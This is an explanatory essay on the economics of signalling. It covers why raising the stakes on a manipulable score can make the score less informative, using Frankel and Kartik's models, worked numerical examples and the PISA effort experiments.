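# Why raising the stakes on a manipulable score can reduce its information

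## What is the claim, and why do differences in gaming matter?

Banks, universities, employers and search engines often base decisions on a number, such as a credit score, an exam mark, a performance rating or a web page's relevance score. The people affected know this, and they can usually raise the number without improving what the bank or university cares about. A borrower can time when to open or close accounts, a student can drill past papers, and a website owner can rewrite text to suit the ranking formula. Economists study such cases as signalling, in which one party takes a visible action that requires money or effort and another draws conclusions from it. They have long asked how informative the action is once everyone knows it is rewarded.

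When people differ in how well they can game a score, a larger reward for scoring well makes the score less informative about quality, because differences in scores then reflect gaming more and quality less. Frankel and Kartik (2019) gave this claim its general form in *Muddled Information*.

The claim is a comparative static, the economist's term for how an outcome changes when one condition changes and everything else stays the same. Here the condition is the size of the reward, and the outcome is how much an observer can learn from the score. For a high-stakes exam, the claim is only that a university would learn more from the same exam, taken by the same students, if less depended on it. The exam may still be the best evidence the university has. Whether higher stakes make scores less informative or more informative depends on assumptions. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper on a Brazilian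 school test, reports that higher stakes made scores more informative about how students later did at college.

The *score*, written x, is the number the observer sees and acts on. The *stakes* are how much the scored person gains from a better judgement. The *natural score*, written η (the Greek letter eta), is what the person would get if nothing depended on the result; Frankel and Kartik call it the "natural action". *Quality* is what the observer wants to know. The basic model sets quality equal to the natural score, which is convenient but sometimes wrong. For example, an able student who has never seen a multiple-choice paper may have a natural score well below her quality.

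*Gaming ability*, written γ (gamma), is how much a person raises the score for a given incentive. Despite its name, it also includes money and willingness. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), a companion paper, gives the example of online shops, where the natural score is the average rating from genuine buyers and the sellers with high gaming ability are the greedy or unscrupulous ones who pay for fake reviews. For a website, gaming ability is the owner's skill at, interest in, or budget for search engine optimisation. The model works without separating these factors. A student who finds cramming easy and a student who badly wants the place both raise their scores more for the same prize, and the observer sees only the result.

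The last term is *informativeness*, the share of the variation in quality that the score predicts. R², the squared correlation between score and quality, measures this share. It runs from 0 (the score predicts none of the variation) to 1 (the score predicts all of it).

### Four people and one score

In this example, two of four candidates have a natural score of 50 and the other two have 60. In each pair, one person can game the score and the other cannot. Gaming adds 2 points when the stakes are low and 10 when they are high, because the same two people try harder. The last column of the table shows a different case, in which all four can game the score equally well.

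| Candidate | Natural score | Can game? | Low stakes: gamers add 2 | High stakes: gamers add 10 | Everyone adds 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | no | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 50 | yes | 52 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 60 | no | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| D | 60 | yes | 62 | 70 | 70 |
| Informativeness (R²) | | | 0.96 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

At low stakes, gaming changes the scores too little to mislead anyone, and an employer who hires the top two gets C and D, the right pair. At high stakes, the employer can still pick out D, but B and C both score 60, so the employer has to choose between them at random for the second job. The best guess about either of them is a natural score of 55, which is 5 points too high for B and 5 too low for C. Informativeness has fallen from 0.96 to 0.50, though none of the four has become better or worse.

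Even if the employer knows that half the candidates game, that gaming adds exactly 10 points, and that it is equally common among strong and weak candidates, she cannot tell whether a candidate who scored 60 is strong or weak. Strong candidates who did not game and weak candidates who did both get that score. Better statistical methods or a larger sample of candidates would not recover the lost information.

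Inflated scores can still be fully informative. In the last column, the average has risen by 10 points, twice as much as in the column before it, but the employer can recover the natural scores by subtracting 10 from everybody's score. If she only wants a ranking, she doesn't even need to do that. She can't make this correction when only some people get a boost and she doesn't know who they are. In Frankel and Kartik's model, too, the score fully reveals the natural score if gaming ability does not vary, however strong the incentive.

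Raise the stakes again, so that gaming adds 20 points. The scores become 50, 70, 60 and 80, and B now outranks C. An employer who hires the top two gets both gamers and only one of the strong candidates. R² for quality drops to 0.20. Meanwhile the score has become a rather good test of something else, since it now predicts 80% of the variation in who can game, up from 4% at low stakes. (With only four possible scores, an employer who knew the table could work backwards from each number to the person. Real candidates have natural scores all along the scale, with no gaps to give them away.)

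### When gaming does no harm

A score can be informative even when people differ greatly in how hard it is for them to get a high score. In the best-known model of signalling, the score is informative only because of those differences. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined an employer hiring from two kinds of worker, one producing 1 and the other 2, without being able to tell them apart. The score is education, which in the model adds nothing to what a worker produces. Education takes time, money and effort, and the model counts these as a single cost. An amount y of education costs a weaker worker y and a better worker y/2.

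Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Weaker workers don't enrol, because that much education would cost them 1.5 and raise their pay by only 1. Better workers do enrol, because it costs them only 0.75. This confirms the employer's belief that educated workers are the better ones, and education predicts productivity perfectly. Any threshold between 1 and 2 would separate the two groups in the same way.

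In this model all education is gaming, in the sense that nobody would acquire any without the reward, so both kinds of worker have a natural score of zero. With no stakes the score would carry no information, so here the reward creates the information. A bigger reward doesn't destroy it either. If the better workers produce and earn 3, and the threshold rises to 3 units, the score sorts workers as well as before. Weaker workers still stay away because they would spend 3 to gain 2, while better workers still enrol because they spend only 1.5 for the same gain.

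Spence remarked that higher thresholds "improve the quality of the sorting not one bit" and merely use up resources. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) calculates that in contests where one winner takes everything, N candidates together use up (N−1)/N of the surplus, or nine-tenths of it when there are ten. Calling higher stakes "harmless" in this benchmark therefore means only that they don't reduce the observer's information. Spence's model also has other stable outcomes, in which all workers get the same level of education and the employer learns nothing from it. But when more and less productive workers choose different levels, higher stakes need not make them harder to tell apart.

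The benchmark assumes that a single hidden trait determines both how good a worker is and how much education costs them. Education always costs better workers less, and in the same proportion, so anyone with a lot of education must be a good worker. Spence called the employer's perfect predictions a special property that depends at least in part on education costs falling exactly in step with rising productivity. He added that random variation in those costs would stop employers from telling people apart perfectly.

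Suppose some weaker workers find study as easy as better workers do, because their parents pay the fees or because they enjoy lectures. They enrol too, so the educated group contains both kinds, and no education threshold can separate them, because study is equally easy for both. Workers now differ in two hidden traits, productivity and ease of study, and the employer has only one number from which to infer both. In the slides for *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2020) attribute the failure to this mismatch between two dimensions of the person and one dimension of behaviour.

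The four candidates also show why higher stakes make the score worse. The gap between a natural 50 and a natural 60 is 10 points without any reward, and it stays at 10 however large the reward gets. The gap between those who game and those who don't starts at zero and grows with the reward. Because the score adds the two together, it measures quality perfectly when there is no reward, and each increase in the stakes makes it depend more on who games. Spence's workers had no differences in score before the incentive, so the incentive could only help the employer. Most scores in actual use probably lie between these two cases: people would differ without any reward, and the reward creates further differences, some of which are related to quality.

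### From favoritism to muddled information

Frankel and Kartik trace their framework to Prendergast and Topel's *Favoritism in Organizations* (1996), which studied a firm that cannot measure a worker's performance objectively. The firm instead uses a supervisor's rating to set the worker's pay and to decide which job suits the worker. The supervisor likes or dislikes the worker, and nobody else knows how strongly. The firm compares the rating with its own rough information and cuts the supervisor's pay when the two differ, so the supervisor weighs that penalty against the satisfaction of helping or hurting the worker. As a result, the distortion in the rating grows in proportion to how much of the worker's pay depends on it. If that dependence doubles, the distortion doubles and its variance, which is what misleads the firm, quadruples. More people then end up in the wrong job. Prendergast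 and Topel cite research on Navy supervisors, who considered the consequences of high and low ratings and adjusted them to get the outcomes they wanted.

In this model, the hidden second trait belongs to the supervisor, and the worker does no gaming. Otherwise the logic is the same as in the example of the four candidates, and a uniform boost is again harmless. If supervisors are known to favour a group by some average amount, the firm allows for it. The rating loses information when the firm is uncertain about the size of the favour. (This assumes a finely graded rating. If the supervisor can report only "good" or "bad", even the average bias is hard to undo.) Where favouritism is costly, the firm does best to tie less pay to the rating and more to things the supervisor cannot influence, such as seniority. Prendergast and Topel also include an effect that later papers dropped. Supervisors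 enjoy this power and will in effect accept lower pay for it, so a firm may knowingly tolerate bad information.

Fischer and Verrecchia applied the idea to company accounts in 2000. A manager sees the firm's true earnings and publishes a report, which may be false, and investors use it to set the share price. Nguyen (2015), in *Reporting Bias*, a set of lecture slides on the model, shows that information is lost because investors do not know how much the manager stands to gain from moving the price, or even whether the manager wants it higher or lower. If they did know, they could work out the bias and subtract it, and the price would respond to reported earnings exactly as strongly as if the report were honest. Instead they discount the report, and they discount it more when they are less sure of the manager's motives or when misreporting is easier. In these models, greater manipulability,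 meaning that everyone can move the score more easily, has the same effect as higher stakes.

The idea appears in Bénabou and Tirole's *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), which tries to explain why rewards for good deeds sometimes backfire. For example, schoolchildren collecting for charity raised less money once they had performance incentives. In the model, people differ in how much they care about the cause and about money, and they want others to think them generous and not greedy. Giving blood without pay is fairly clear evidence of caring, but a paid donor might be generous or might need the cash. Bénabou and Tirole write that a reward acts like an increase in the ratio of noise to signal. Publicity can have the same effect if some people want praise more than others, because observers may suspect that a public good deed was done for praise. The loss of information also changes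 behaviour, because some people stop giving once it earns them less credit.

Each of these models had its own setting, and the two later ones relied on convenient mathematical forms that make people's responses linear. *Muddled Information* asked how much of the result holds without those forms. Frankel and Kartik let a person weigh the benefit of a better reputation against the cost of raising the score, which depends on both the person's natural score and gaming ability. They set out general conditions under which higher stakes leave the observer knowing less about natural scores and more about gaming ability. They also stressed, as the earlier papers had not, that showing the score to new observers can harm the existing ones. Suppose landlords and employers start to consult a credit score that only lenders used before. Borrowers now have more to gain from a good score, so those who know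 how to game it do so more, and lenders can learn less from it about who will repay, even though they use it the same way as before.

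## How do higher stakes lower the information in a score?

The example of the four candidates assumed 2 points of gaming at low stakes and 10 at high stakes. It did not explain why the gamers stop at 10, or what they do once the employer becomes suspicious and gives scores less weight. A model simple enough to solve by hand can explain both.

### How far a person will game

Each person has a natural score η and a gaming ability γ, and chooses a score x. The reward depends on the observer's estimate of the natural score, written η̂ ("eta-hat"). In the leading example in their slides, Frankel and Kartik suppose that the person picks x to make this quantity as large as possible:

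s·η̂(x) − (x − η)²/γ

The first part is the benefit, where the stakes, s, are what one extra point in the observer's estimate is worth to the person. The second part is the cost of gaming. It is zero at the natural score and grows with the square of the distance from it, so each further point adds more cost than the last. Dividing by γ lowers this cost for people who are good at gaming.

Suppose the observer's estimate rises by β for every extra point of score. This β is the weight on the score. One more point then earns the person sβ. For someone already x − η points above her natural score, it costs 2(x − η)/γ, the derivative of the cost. She stops where the two are equal, which gives

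x = η + mβγ, with m = s/2.

Candidate B has a natural score of 50 and a gaming ability of γ = 1. Each point in the employer's estimate is worth $40 to her, and the employer raises the estimate by half a point for each point of score, so a point of score earns her $20. Adding b points costs her b² dollars in total. The tenth point therefore costs $19 and the eleventh $21, so she stops at ten. Candidate D also has a gaming ability of 1 and adds ten points too. A and C cannot game (γ = 0), so they stay at their natural scores.

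B and D start ten points apart but add the same amount, because the effort required depends only on the distance from the natural score. B needs to know only how hard she finds it to add points, not what her natural score is.

The formula multiplies the stakes by the weight because people respond to the reward per point of score. If either is zero, because the observer ignores the score or nobody cares about the observer's opinion, there is no gaming, however large the other is. Manipulability also acts through m, so halving the effort everyone needs to game the score has the same effect on scores as doubling the stakes.

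The formula stays the same if γ stands for how badly a person wants the reward instead of how easily she can game. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik add another reading, in which everybody pays the same price for effort and γ measures how much a unit of effort adds to the score. They apply it to a firm that judges an employee's talent by the output of an earlier project. (If the firm wants people whose effort goes further for their own sake, the conclusions below can change.)

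### How much weight the score deserves

The observer has the reverse problem. She takes people's behaviour as given and looks for the best forecast of η from x. If she uses a straight-line forecast and wants the squared errors to be as small as possible, the best weight is the slope of an ordinary regression:

β = Cov(x, η)/Var(x)

The covariance in the numerator measures how much scores and natural scores move together, and the variance in the denominator measures how widely scores are spread. When nobody games the score, x equals η, so the slope is 1.

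Now suppose that natural scores and gaming ability are uncorrelated, so that strong candidates are neither better nor worse at gaming than weak ones. Write σ_η and σ_γ for the standard deviations of the two traits. Gaming then adds to the spread of scores without adding to the covariance, and the best weight becomes

β = σ_η² / (σ_η² + m²β²σ_γ²).

This fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from natural scores. When the traits are uncorrelated, it also equals R², the squared correlation between the score x and the natural score η, which is Cov(x, η)² / (Var(x) Var(η)). So if half the variance in scores comes from gaming, the score predicts half the variance in natural scores, and an employer who sees someone score 10 points above the average should estimate that person's natural score to be 5 points above it.

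The average amount of gaming does not appear in the fraction, because the constant in the regression line absorbs it. When the gamers add ten points, the four candidates average 60 instead of 55, so the employer's forecast is 55 + 0.5(x − 60). That gives 50 for A, 55 for B and C, and 60 for D.

### Why both conditions must hold at once

The weight β now appears on both sides of the equation because it determines how much people game the score, which in turn determines the best weight.

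An employer who overlooks this will keep finding that her rule is wrong. Suppose she first collects scores when nothing depends on them. They equal the natural scores, so she adopts a weight of 1. With the stakes at $40, each point of score then earns the gamers $40, and they add 20 points. The scores come out as 50, 70, 60 and 80, and the best weight is 0.2. When she switches to 0.2, the gamers add only 4 points, and the best weight becomes 0.86. When she switches to 0.86, they add 17 points.

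A weight is a fixed point if it gives the best forecast from the scores after the gamers have responded to it. The only positive fixed point here is 0.5. At that weight, the gamers add ten points, and the best weight for the resulting scores is still 0.5, so it needs no further adjustment.

Frankel and Kartik offer two reasons to expect it in practice. A single powerful observer, such as a search engine, may keep re-estimating until her rule needs no more changes. Or competition may do the work. A bank that gave credit scores less weight than the data justified would put itself at a disadvantage to its rivals, and the same goes for colleges that use an admission test, so the market settles at the fixed point though no single bank or college aims for it. (A powerful observer who can commit to a lower weight does better than the fixed point.)

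Re-estimating the weight every year may lead to the fixed point only slowly, or not at all. In the $40 example, the swings shrink slowly, with the weight going from 0.86 to 0.25, 0.80 and then 0.28. If the stakes are five times as high, the swings never die out. An employer who fully re-estimates every year, facing candidates who fully adjust every year, ends up alternating between a weight of about 0.99 and a weight of about 0.01, with the gamers adding 99 points one year and 1 point the next. She can avoid this by moving only halfway to the new estimate each time, which takes her from 1 to 0.50, 0.27 and then 0.20, where she can stay. The fixed point therefore describes a settled practice better than it describes the first few years after a score becomes important.

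### Solving for the fixed point

One number is enough to describe the whole situation:

k = mσ_γ/σ_η

Suppose the observer took scores at face value, with a weight of 1. Then k is how widely gaming would spread the scores, compared with the spread of natural scores. A k of 2 means twice as widely. Higher stakes, cheaper gaming or bigger differences in gaming ability all raise k. Dividing the top and bottom of the earlier fraction by σ_η² gives β = 1/(1 + k²β²), or

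β + k²β³ = 1.

The left side grows steadily as β rises from zero, so exactly one value of β solves the equation. A larger k makes the left side bigger at any β, so the solution is smaller. Since β equals R² here, a smaller β means the score is less informative.

When the stakes rise, the score must lose information. If it stayed just as informative, the observer would give it the same weight as before, so each point would be worth more to the people scored. They would then game the score more, making it less informative. It couldn't become more informative either, because the observer would then give it more weight, and people would have even more reason to game it.

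The score can't lose all its information, though. If it contained none, the observer would ignore it, so nobody would game it, and everyone's score would then equal their natural score exactly. The weight and R² approach zero without reaching it as the stakes grow without limit, and both approach 1 as the stakes shrink to nothing.

| k | Weight on the score, and R², at the fixed point | Share of score variation due to gaming ability | R² if the weight stays at 1 |
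|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.001 |

Most of these are easy to check. For k = 2, the equation becomes 0.5 + 4 × 0.125 = 1, and for k = 10 it becomes 0.2 + 100 × 0.008 = 1.

Gaming ability explains the variation in scores that natural scores do not. When the two traits are uncorrelated, the third column is also the R² for predicting a person's gaming ability from her score. The two R² values therefore always add up to 1, so as a score becomes less informative about one trait, it becomes equally more informative about the other. If more depended on ratings, a sales platform would learn more from them about which sellers buy fake reviews, but its customers would learn less about how good the sellers are.

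The table also shows how much new observers can harm existing ones. If landlords and employers also start using the credit score that lenders use, and borrowers then have five times as much to gain from a good one, k might rise from 2 to 10. The share of the variation in natural scores that lenders can predict would drop from 0.5 to 0.2.

R² also depends on the spread of natural scores, so comparing it between different groups is risky. Suppose an exam has k = 1 in a group whose natural scores have a spread of 10 points, and a more selective group with a spread of only 5 takes the same exam. With the same stakes and the same differences in gaming ability, k doubles to 2 and R² falls from 0.68 to 0.50. But the typical forecast error also falls, from 5.6 points to 3.5, because the second group's natural scores vary less. Comparing the same group at different stakes avoids this problem.

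The effect of raising the stakes depends on how high they already are. Doubling k from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers R² by 0.03, doubling it from 1 to 2 lowers it by 0.18, and doubling it from 10 to 20 lowers it by 0.07. If a researcher compares a score before and after the stakes rise and finds little change, people may have hardly gamed the score in either period, or they may have already gamed it heavily before the rise.

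### What the observer's distrust saves

The last column of the table shows R² if the observer never grew suspicious and the weight stayed at 1. R² would then be 1/(1 + k²), which falls sharply as k rises. It would be 0.2 instead of 0.5 at k = 2, and about 0.01 instead of 0.2 at k = 10.

When k is large, the fixed-point weight β is much smaller than 1, so the equation is approximately k²β³ = 1 and R² is roughly proportional to k^(−2/3). If the weight stays at 1, R² is roughly proportional to k^(−2). Multiplying already high stakes by eight therefore cuts R² to about a quarter of its previous level at the fixed point, and to about one sixty-fourth if the weight stays at 1.

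Distrust limits gaming by lowering the reward for each point of score. In the example with four candidates, the gamers add 10 points when the stakes are $40. Stakes of $80 would lead them to add 20 points if the employer kept the weight at 0.5, but she responds to the extra gaming by cutting it to 0.2, so the stakes have to be $200. Adding 30 points takes $600. In general, if gaming spreads the scores g times as widely as natural differences do, then k = g + g³, so at high stakes the prize has to grow almost with the cube of the gaming. Gaming still grows with the stakes because the employer's suspicion never fully offsets the larger prize. If it did, the score would be as informative as before, and she would have no reason for the added suspicion.

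R² measures how much an observer could learn from the scores if she read them in the best way. Frankel and Kartik call the error that remains even in the best forecast "information loss". An observer who keeps the weight at 1 isn't using the best forecast, so she adds a further error, which they call "misallocation loss".

Here is the average squared error three employers would make with the stakes at $40. Each knows the average inflation and allows for it.

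| Employer's rule | Estimates for A, B, C, D (true values 50, 50, 60, 60) | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score (weight 0) | 55, 55, 55, 55 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Fixed point (weight 0.5) | 50, 55, 55, 60 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Face value (weight 1) | 40, 60, 50, 70 | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Nobody games a score that the employer ignores, so the score is perfectly informative, but she makes no use of it. The employer who takes scores at face value is wrong by 10 points about every candidate, twice as far off as if she had ignored them. Taking a score at face value can be worse than ignoring it whenever the score is manipulable enough. A fixed-point rule always beats ignoring the score, so an observer who gives the score the right weight is better off using it even when higher stakes have removed most of its information.

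### Beyond straight lines and squared costs

The numbers so far rest on convenient assumptions, and some of these matter more than others.

Allowing only straight-line forecasts is no restriction when the two traits have an elliptical joint distribution, such as the two-dimensional normal distribution. If people game in proportion to γ, the best forecast is then a straight line, and a straight-line forecast in turn makes it best for people to game in proportion to γ. Frankel and Kartik point out that the fixed point therefore survives even if both sides can use any rule. With other distributions, β is only the best straight-line weight, and a forecast that isn't a straight line might extract more information from the scores.

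"Less information" can also mean different things. A falling R² means larger squared errors from a straight-line forecast. In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell proposed a stricter standard, under which one source is less informative than another only if it wouldn't help anyone do better at any decision. If the traits are normally distributed, the decline meets this standard too, as Frankel and Kartik note. The reason is easiest to see when the traits are also uncorrelated. Someone with the low-stakes scores could then imitate the high-stakes scores by adding random noise, so the low-stakes scores are at least as useful for any decision.

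The stricter claim can fail without normality. If the gamers among the four candidates add 20 points instead of 10, R² falls from 0.5 to 0.2. But B and C no longer share a score, so the scores become more informative by Blackwell's standard. The example is artificial, but it shows that a general theorem has to specify which kind of information it covers.

The speed of the decline depends on the assumption that the cost of gaming grows with the square of the points added. If it grows with the cube instead, gaming rises only with the square root of the reward per point, and the fixed point solves β + kβ² = 1 (with k rescaled so that the two cases agree at k = 2). R² is then 0.27 at k = 10 and 0.17 at k = 30, instead of 0.20 and 0.10, so the score still loses information, but more slowly. If there is a hard limit to how many points anyone can add, the score stops losing information once every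 gamer has reached it. The figures in the table can't be applied to a real exam, because the shape of the cost there is unknown.

The linear model also has no maximum score. On a scale that has one, strong candidates can cluster at the maximum, and Frankel and Kartik observe that this may make the score less informative even if everybody games it equally well.

*Muddled Information* allows more general benefits and costs. The person maximises V(η̂, s) − C(x; η, γ), where V is the value of having the observer estimate one's natural score at η̂ when the stakes are s, and C is what it costs someone with natural score η and gaming ability γ to reach the score x. In the linear model, V is s times η̂ and C is (x − η)²/γ. Frankel and Kartik's slides state the general result under broad assumptions on V and C. It applies in equilibrium, where the observer's beliefs and people's choices fit each other,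 as they do at the fixed point. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik find the same shift of information, from natural scores to gaming ability, when a score becomes easier to manipulate. The shift therefore does not depend on linearity, although the exact adding-up to 1 does.

In the general model, people care directly about what the observer thinks of them. The model doesn't include a hiring or lending decision, so the result applies both to a borrower's interest rate and to a donor's reputation for generosity.

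## When does the effect vanish or reverse?

In the linear model, higher stakes always make a score less informative. This result depends on the assumptions that people differ in gaming ability, that gaming ability is unrelated to the natural score, and that the observer cares only about the natural score. Changing any of them changes how much information the score loses, and sometimes higher stakes then make the score more informative.

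### Equal gaming and the top of the scale

If everyone has the same gaming ability, k is zero at any stakes and the score loses no information, as when all four candidates gained 10 points.

If every candidate can raise their score by the same amount, the scores stay as informative as before only while the scale has room at the top. Suppose three candidates with natural scores of 80, 90 and 95 take an exam with a maximum of 100, and each can add 10 points. They score 90, 100 and 100, so the scores no longer distinguish the last two.

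Frankel and Kartik analyze an extreme case, a test with only two results, pass and fail. Strong candidates pass without any gaming. Weak candidates can pass only by gaming the test, which lowers each one's payoff by the same amount, c. Suppose half the candidates are strong, and a candidate gains s from being seen as certainly strong instead of certainly weak.

When the stakes s are below c, weak candidates don't try to pass, so the result separates the two groups perfectly. When s is above 2c, they all pass, and the result carries no information. In between, just enough weak candidates pass to bring the value of a pass down to its cost, c, and R² is 2c/s − 1. Doubling the stakes from c to 2c therefore lowers R² from 1 to 0.

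R² can reach zero here, unlike in the linear model, because people keep gaming the test even when passing is no longer evidence of anything. They do so because anyone who failed would be the only one, and the observer would know he was weak. A university can see bunching by counting the candidates with the maximum score, but it has no way to count those who had tutors.

### When strong candidates game better, or worse

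Frankel and Kartik expect natural scores and gaming ability to be positively correlated in university admissions, because better-off families can provide both good schooling and test preparation. They find a negative correlation plausible among online sellers, since a seller who buys fake reviews may also skimp on product quality. If ρ is the correlation between the two traits and a = kβ is the spread of gaming relative to the spread of natural scores, then R² = (1 + ρa)²/(1 + 2ρa + a²). At k = 2 the fixed-point weight is 0.5 whether ρ is 0.5, 0 or −0.5, but R² is 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 respectively. Gaming removes less information when it mostly adds to a lead that strong candidates already have. With ρ = 0.5, R² stays above 0.25 at any stakes, because even a pure test of gaming ability would predict natural scores that well.

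With a negative correlation, the weight on the score can rise at first as gaming becomes easier. At ρ = −0.5 and k = 0.23, for example, the best weight is 1.08, compared with 1 when nobody games. Weak candidates add more points than strong ones, which squeezes the scores together, so each remaining point of difference represents more than a point of natural score. R² has still fallen, to 0.94, so a rising weight doesn't show that the score is better. R² can rise again only if the reward per point becomes so large that weak candidates overtake strong ones on average. A high score would then indicate weakness, and an observer who noticed would stop rewarding it. Frankel and Kartik prove that, whatever the correlation, easier manipulation raises the smallest error an observer can achieve with a straight-line rule.

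### When the observer also values gaming ability

Some of what makes up gaming ability may be worth having. A student who can make herself prepare for an exam may also prepare well for later courses. Frankel and Kartik allow for this by making quality a mixture of the two traits:

quality = (1 − κ)η + κγ

Here κ (kappa) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much gaming ability matters to the observer. Suppose the traits are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The score, η + mβγ, is a mixture of the same traits, but usually in different proportions. When nothing depends on it, it contains no γ at all, which is too little for this observer. As the reward per point grows, so does the share of γ, until the proportions in the score match those in quality. That happens at

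mβ = κ/(1 − κ).

At that point the score is simply quality divided by 1 − κ, and R² is 1. If the reward grows further, the score contains too much γ. The full formula is

R² = (1 − κ + κmβ)² / [(1 + m²β²)((1 − κ)² + κ²)],

and its slope has the same sign as κ − (1 − κ)mβ. So R² rises all the way to the turning point and falls all the way after it.

The table gives the results for κ = 1/3, with the weight always at its fixed point.

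| Stakes and manipulability, m | Weight β | mβ | R² for quality | R² for the natural score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 3.33 | 0.40 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 7.5 | 0.27 | 2.00 | 0.64 | 0.20 |

The last column necessarily falls from the start. An observer with κ = 1/3 learns more as m rises to 0.75 and less as it rises further, but she still learns more than she would with no stakes until m passes 3.33. Higher stakes can therefore make the same exam more informative for one user and less informative for another. An exam on the rising part of the κ = 1/3 curve would become more informative as its stakes rose, as the Brazilian test in *Stakes and Signals* did.

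The fixed point is exactly at the peak when m = κ/(1 − κ)², which gives κ = 0.38 at m = 1 and κ = 0.5 at m = 2. The same threshold appears in Frankel and Kartik's Proposition 5, which is about a different question: whether an observer who can commit to a rule should give the score less weight than at the fixed point, or more. She should lower the weight to discourage gaming if κ is below the threshold, because the score already contains too much γ, and raise it if κ is above the threshold, because the score contains too little. With κ = 1/3 and m = 1, for instance, she should lower it.

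All this makes the generous assumption that the observer values everything that contributes to gaming ability. Suppose instead that diligence and parents' money each independently account for half of the variance in γ, and that only diligence counts towards quality. With κ still at 1/3, R² starts at 0.89, peaks at 0.94 when mβ is 0.25, and then falls. The gain is about a quarter of what it was before, and the peak comes at half the previous reward per point. Anyone who defends a high-stakes exam on the grounds that it rewards diligence therefore needs to know why some students gain more points than others when the stakes rise.

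### When people don't try

The natural score may be a poor measure of quality. If nothing depends on a test, some students won't try, and the observer can't tell those who don't know the answer from those who don't care.

Suppose two students know enough to score 50 and two know enough to score 60, but one student in each pair is bored and drops 10 points. The scores are 50, 40, 60 and 50, and the R² between scores and knowledge is 0.50. Ten points of gaming caused the same loss among the four job candidates, but here it happens at zero stakes. A reward just large enough to make everyone try would raise R² to 1.

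The best-known test of this kind is the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives to 15-year-olds every three years or so. Governments care a lot about the results, but the students have nothing to gain from them. Education Week's *If Students Aren’t Trying on International Tests* (2018) reports research that classed some students in each country as not taking the test seriously. Their share ranged from 14% in Korea to 67% in Brazil, and was about 23% in the United States. Wealthier students and less skilled students tended to take the test less seriously. So did students in countries with more high-stakes exams, perhaps because they had learned which tests they could ignore.

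These percentages depend on judgement calls about what counts as not trying. The OECD looks at how performance changes during the test, reasoning that what students know stays the same throughout, so any change must come from effort. Anaya and Zamarro (2020) find in *The role of student effort on performance in PISA* that their effort measures explain 36% to 40% of the variation in scores between countries. That may overstate the role of motivation. A student whose answers get worse towards the end may be bored, but she may also work slowly or find it hard to concentrate for long. The user of the score may want to know about her speed and concentration.

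An experiment can separate motivation from ability by changing only the reward. *Measuring Success in Education* (Gneezy, List and colleagues, 2019) reports such an experiment in two high schools in the United States and four in Shanghai. Tenth-grade students had 25 minutes to answer 25 mathematics questions from earlier PISA tests. The researchers gave each student in a randomly chosen group an envelope containing $25, or the equivalent in Chinese currency, and told them they would lose $1 for every question they got wrong or left blank. The other students took the same test for no money.

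The trial's registry entry (Gneezy, 2018) lists 447 American and 656 Shanghai students. Unpaid students averaged 10.2 correct answers in the American schools and 20.5 in Shanghai. Paying students did not change scores in Shanghai. In the American schools, it raised scores by 1.4 to 1.6 questions, or 0.20 to 0.23 standard deviations, according to the 2017 working paper by Gneezy, List and colleagues.

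The working paper also shows where the extra points came from. Unpaid American students left many questions blank in the second half of the test, although wrong answers carried no penalty. Paid students were about 10 percentage points more likely to attempt those later questions. The share of attempted questions that they got right also rose, by about 4 percentage points, so they weren't just guessing. The weakest students attempted more questions too, but their scores hardly moved, presumably because they did not know the material. Most of the gain went to students whose predicted scores were near the American average. The unpaid test had therefore understated the gap between average and weak students.

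A ceiling effect could explain the result in Shanghai, where the average score was already 20.5 out of 25. Gneezy and colleagues doubt it, because the largest gain there in the first wave was at the highest-performing school. They think it more likely that the students were already trying as hard as they could.

Gneezy and colleagues estimate that if the American gain carried over to the real PISA, it would add 22 to 24 points to the US mathematics score, enough to move the country from 36th to 19th place in 2012. The jump is so large partly because countries are bunched closely in the middle of the table. In the experiment, the money closed only about a seventh of the ten-question gap between the American and Shanghai students. Neither group was nationally representative, and one of the two American schools was a private boarding school.

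Low effort also distorts comparisons within a country. Among the American students, the money raised boys' scores by 1.8 questions and girls' by 1.0. Anaya and Zamarro estimate that allowing for effort could make the gap between boys and girls in PISA mathematics up to 12 times wider, in favour of boys.

The students learned about the money only minutes before the test, so they had no time to cram or hire a tutor. The experiment therefore isolates effort on the day, but it leaves out most of what people do to game an exam that matters to them. Gneezy and colleagues warn that the result may not extend to university entrance exams, where students already have strong reasons to try. They also did not check whether the scores of paid students predicted anything better, such as later grades, so the claim that the money made the scores more informative relies on the reasonable assumption that a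 student who tries shows more of what she knows.

Together with the model, this suggests that informativeness first rises with the stakes and then falls. A small reward is enough to make people read the questions and finish the test, and once everyone does, a bigger reward can't add to that benefit. But gaming can keep growing with the reward as long as the scale has room. So it would be a mistake to treat scores from a test nobody cared about as the true values and every later departure from them as distortion.

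### When the effort is worth having

Sometimes the effort that makes a score less informative is useful in itself. Frankel and Kartik mention a firm that judges an employee by her work on a project and also profits from the project, and a school that wants its pupils to study. Both should offer a larger reward than they would if they cared only about accurate judgements. By contrast, a government that decides who qualifies for a benefit has a reason besides accuracy to keep the reward for gaming low, because the effort citizens put into looking eligible burdens them and produces nothing.

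If the four candidates are instead pupils who add points by studying, raising the stakes from $40 to $200 leads the two who respond to add 20 points each instead of 10, which raises the average score by 5 points. But the typical error in estimating a pupil's natural score also grows, from 3.5 to 4.5 points. A school that mainly wants its pupils to learn would probably accept the larger error, but a university choosing among them might not.

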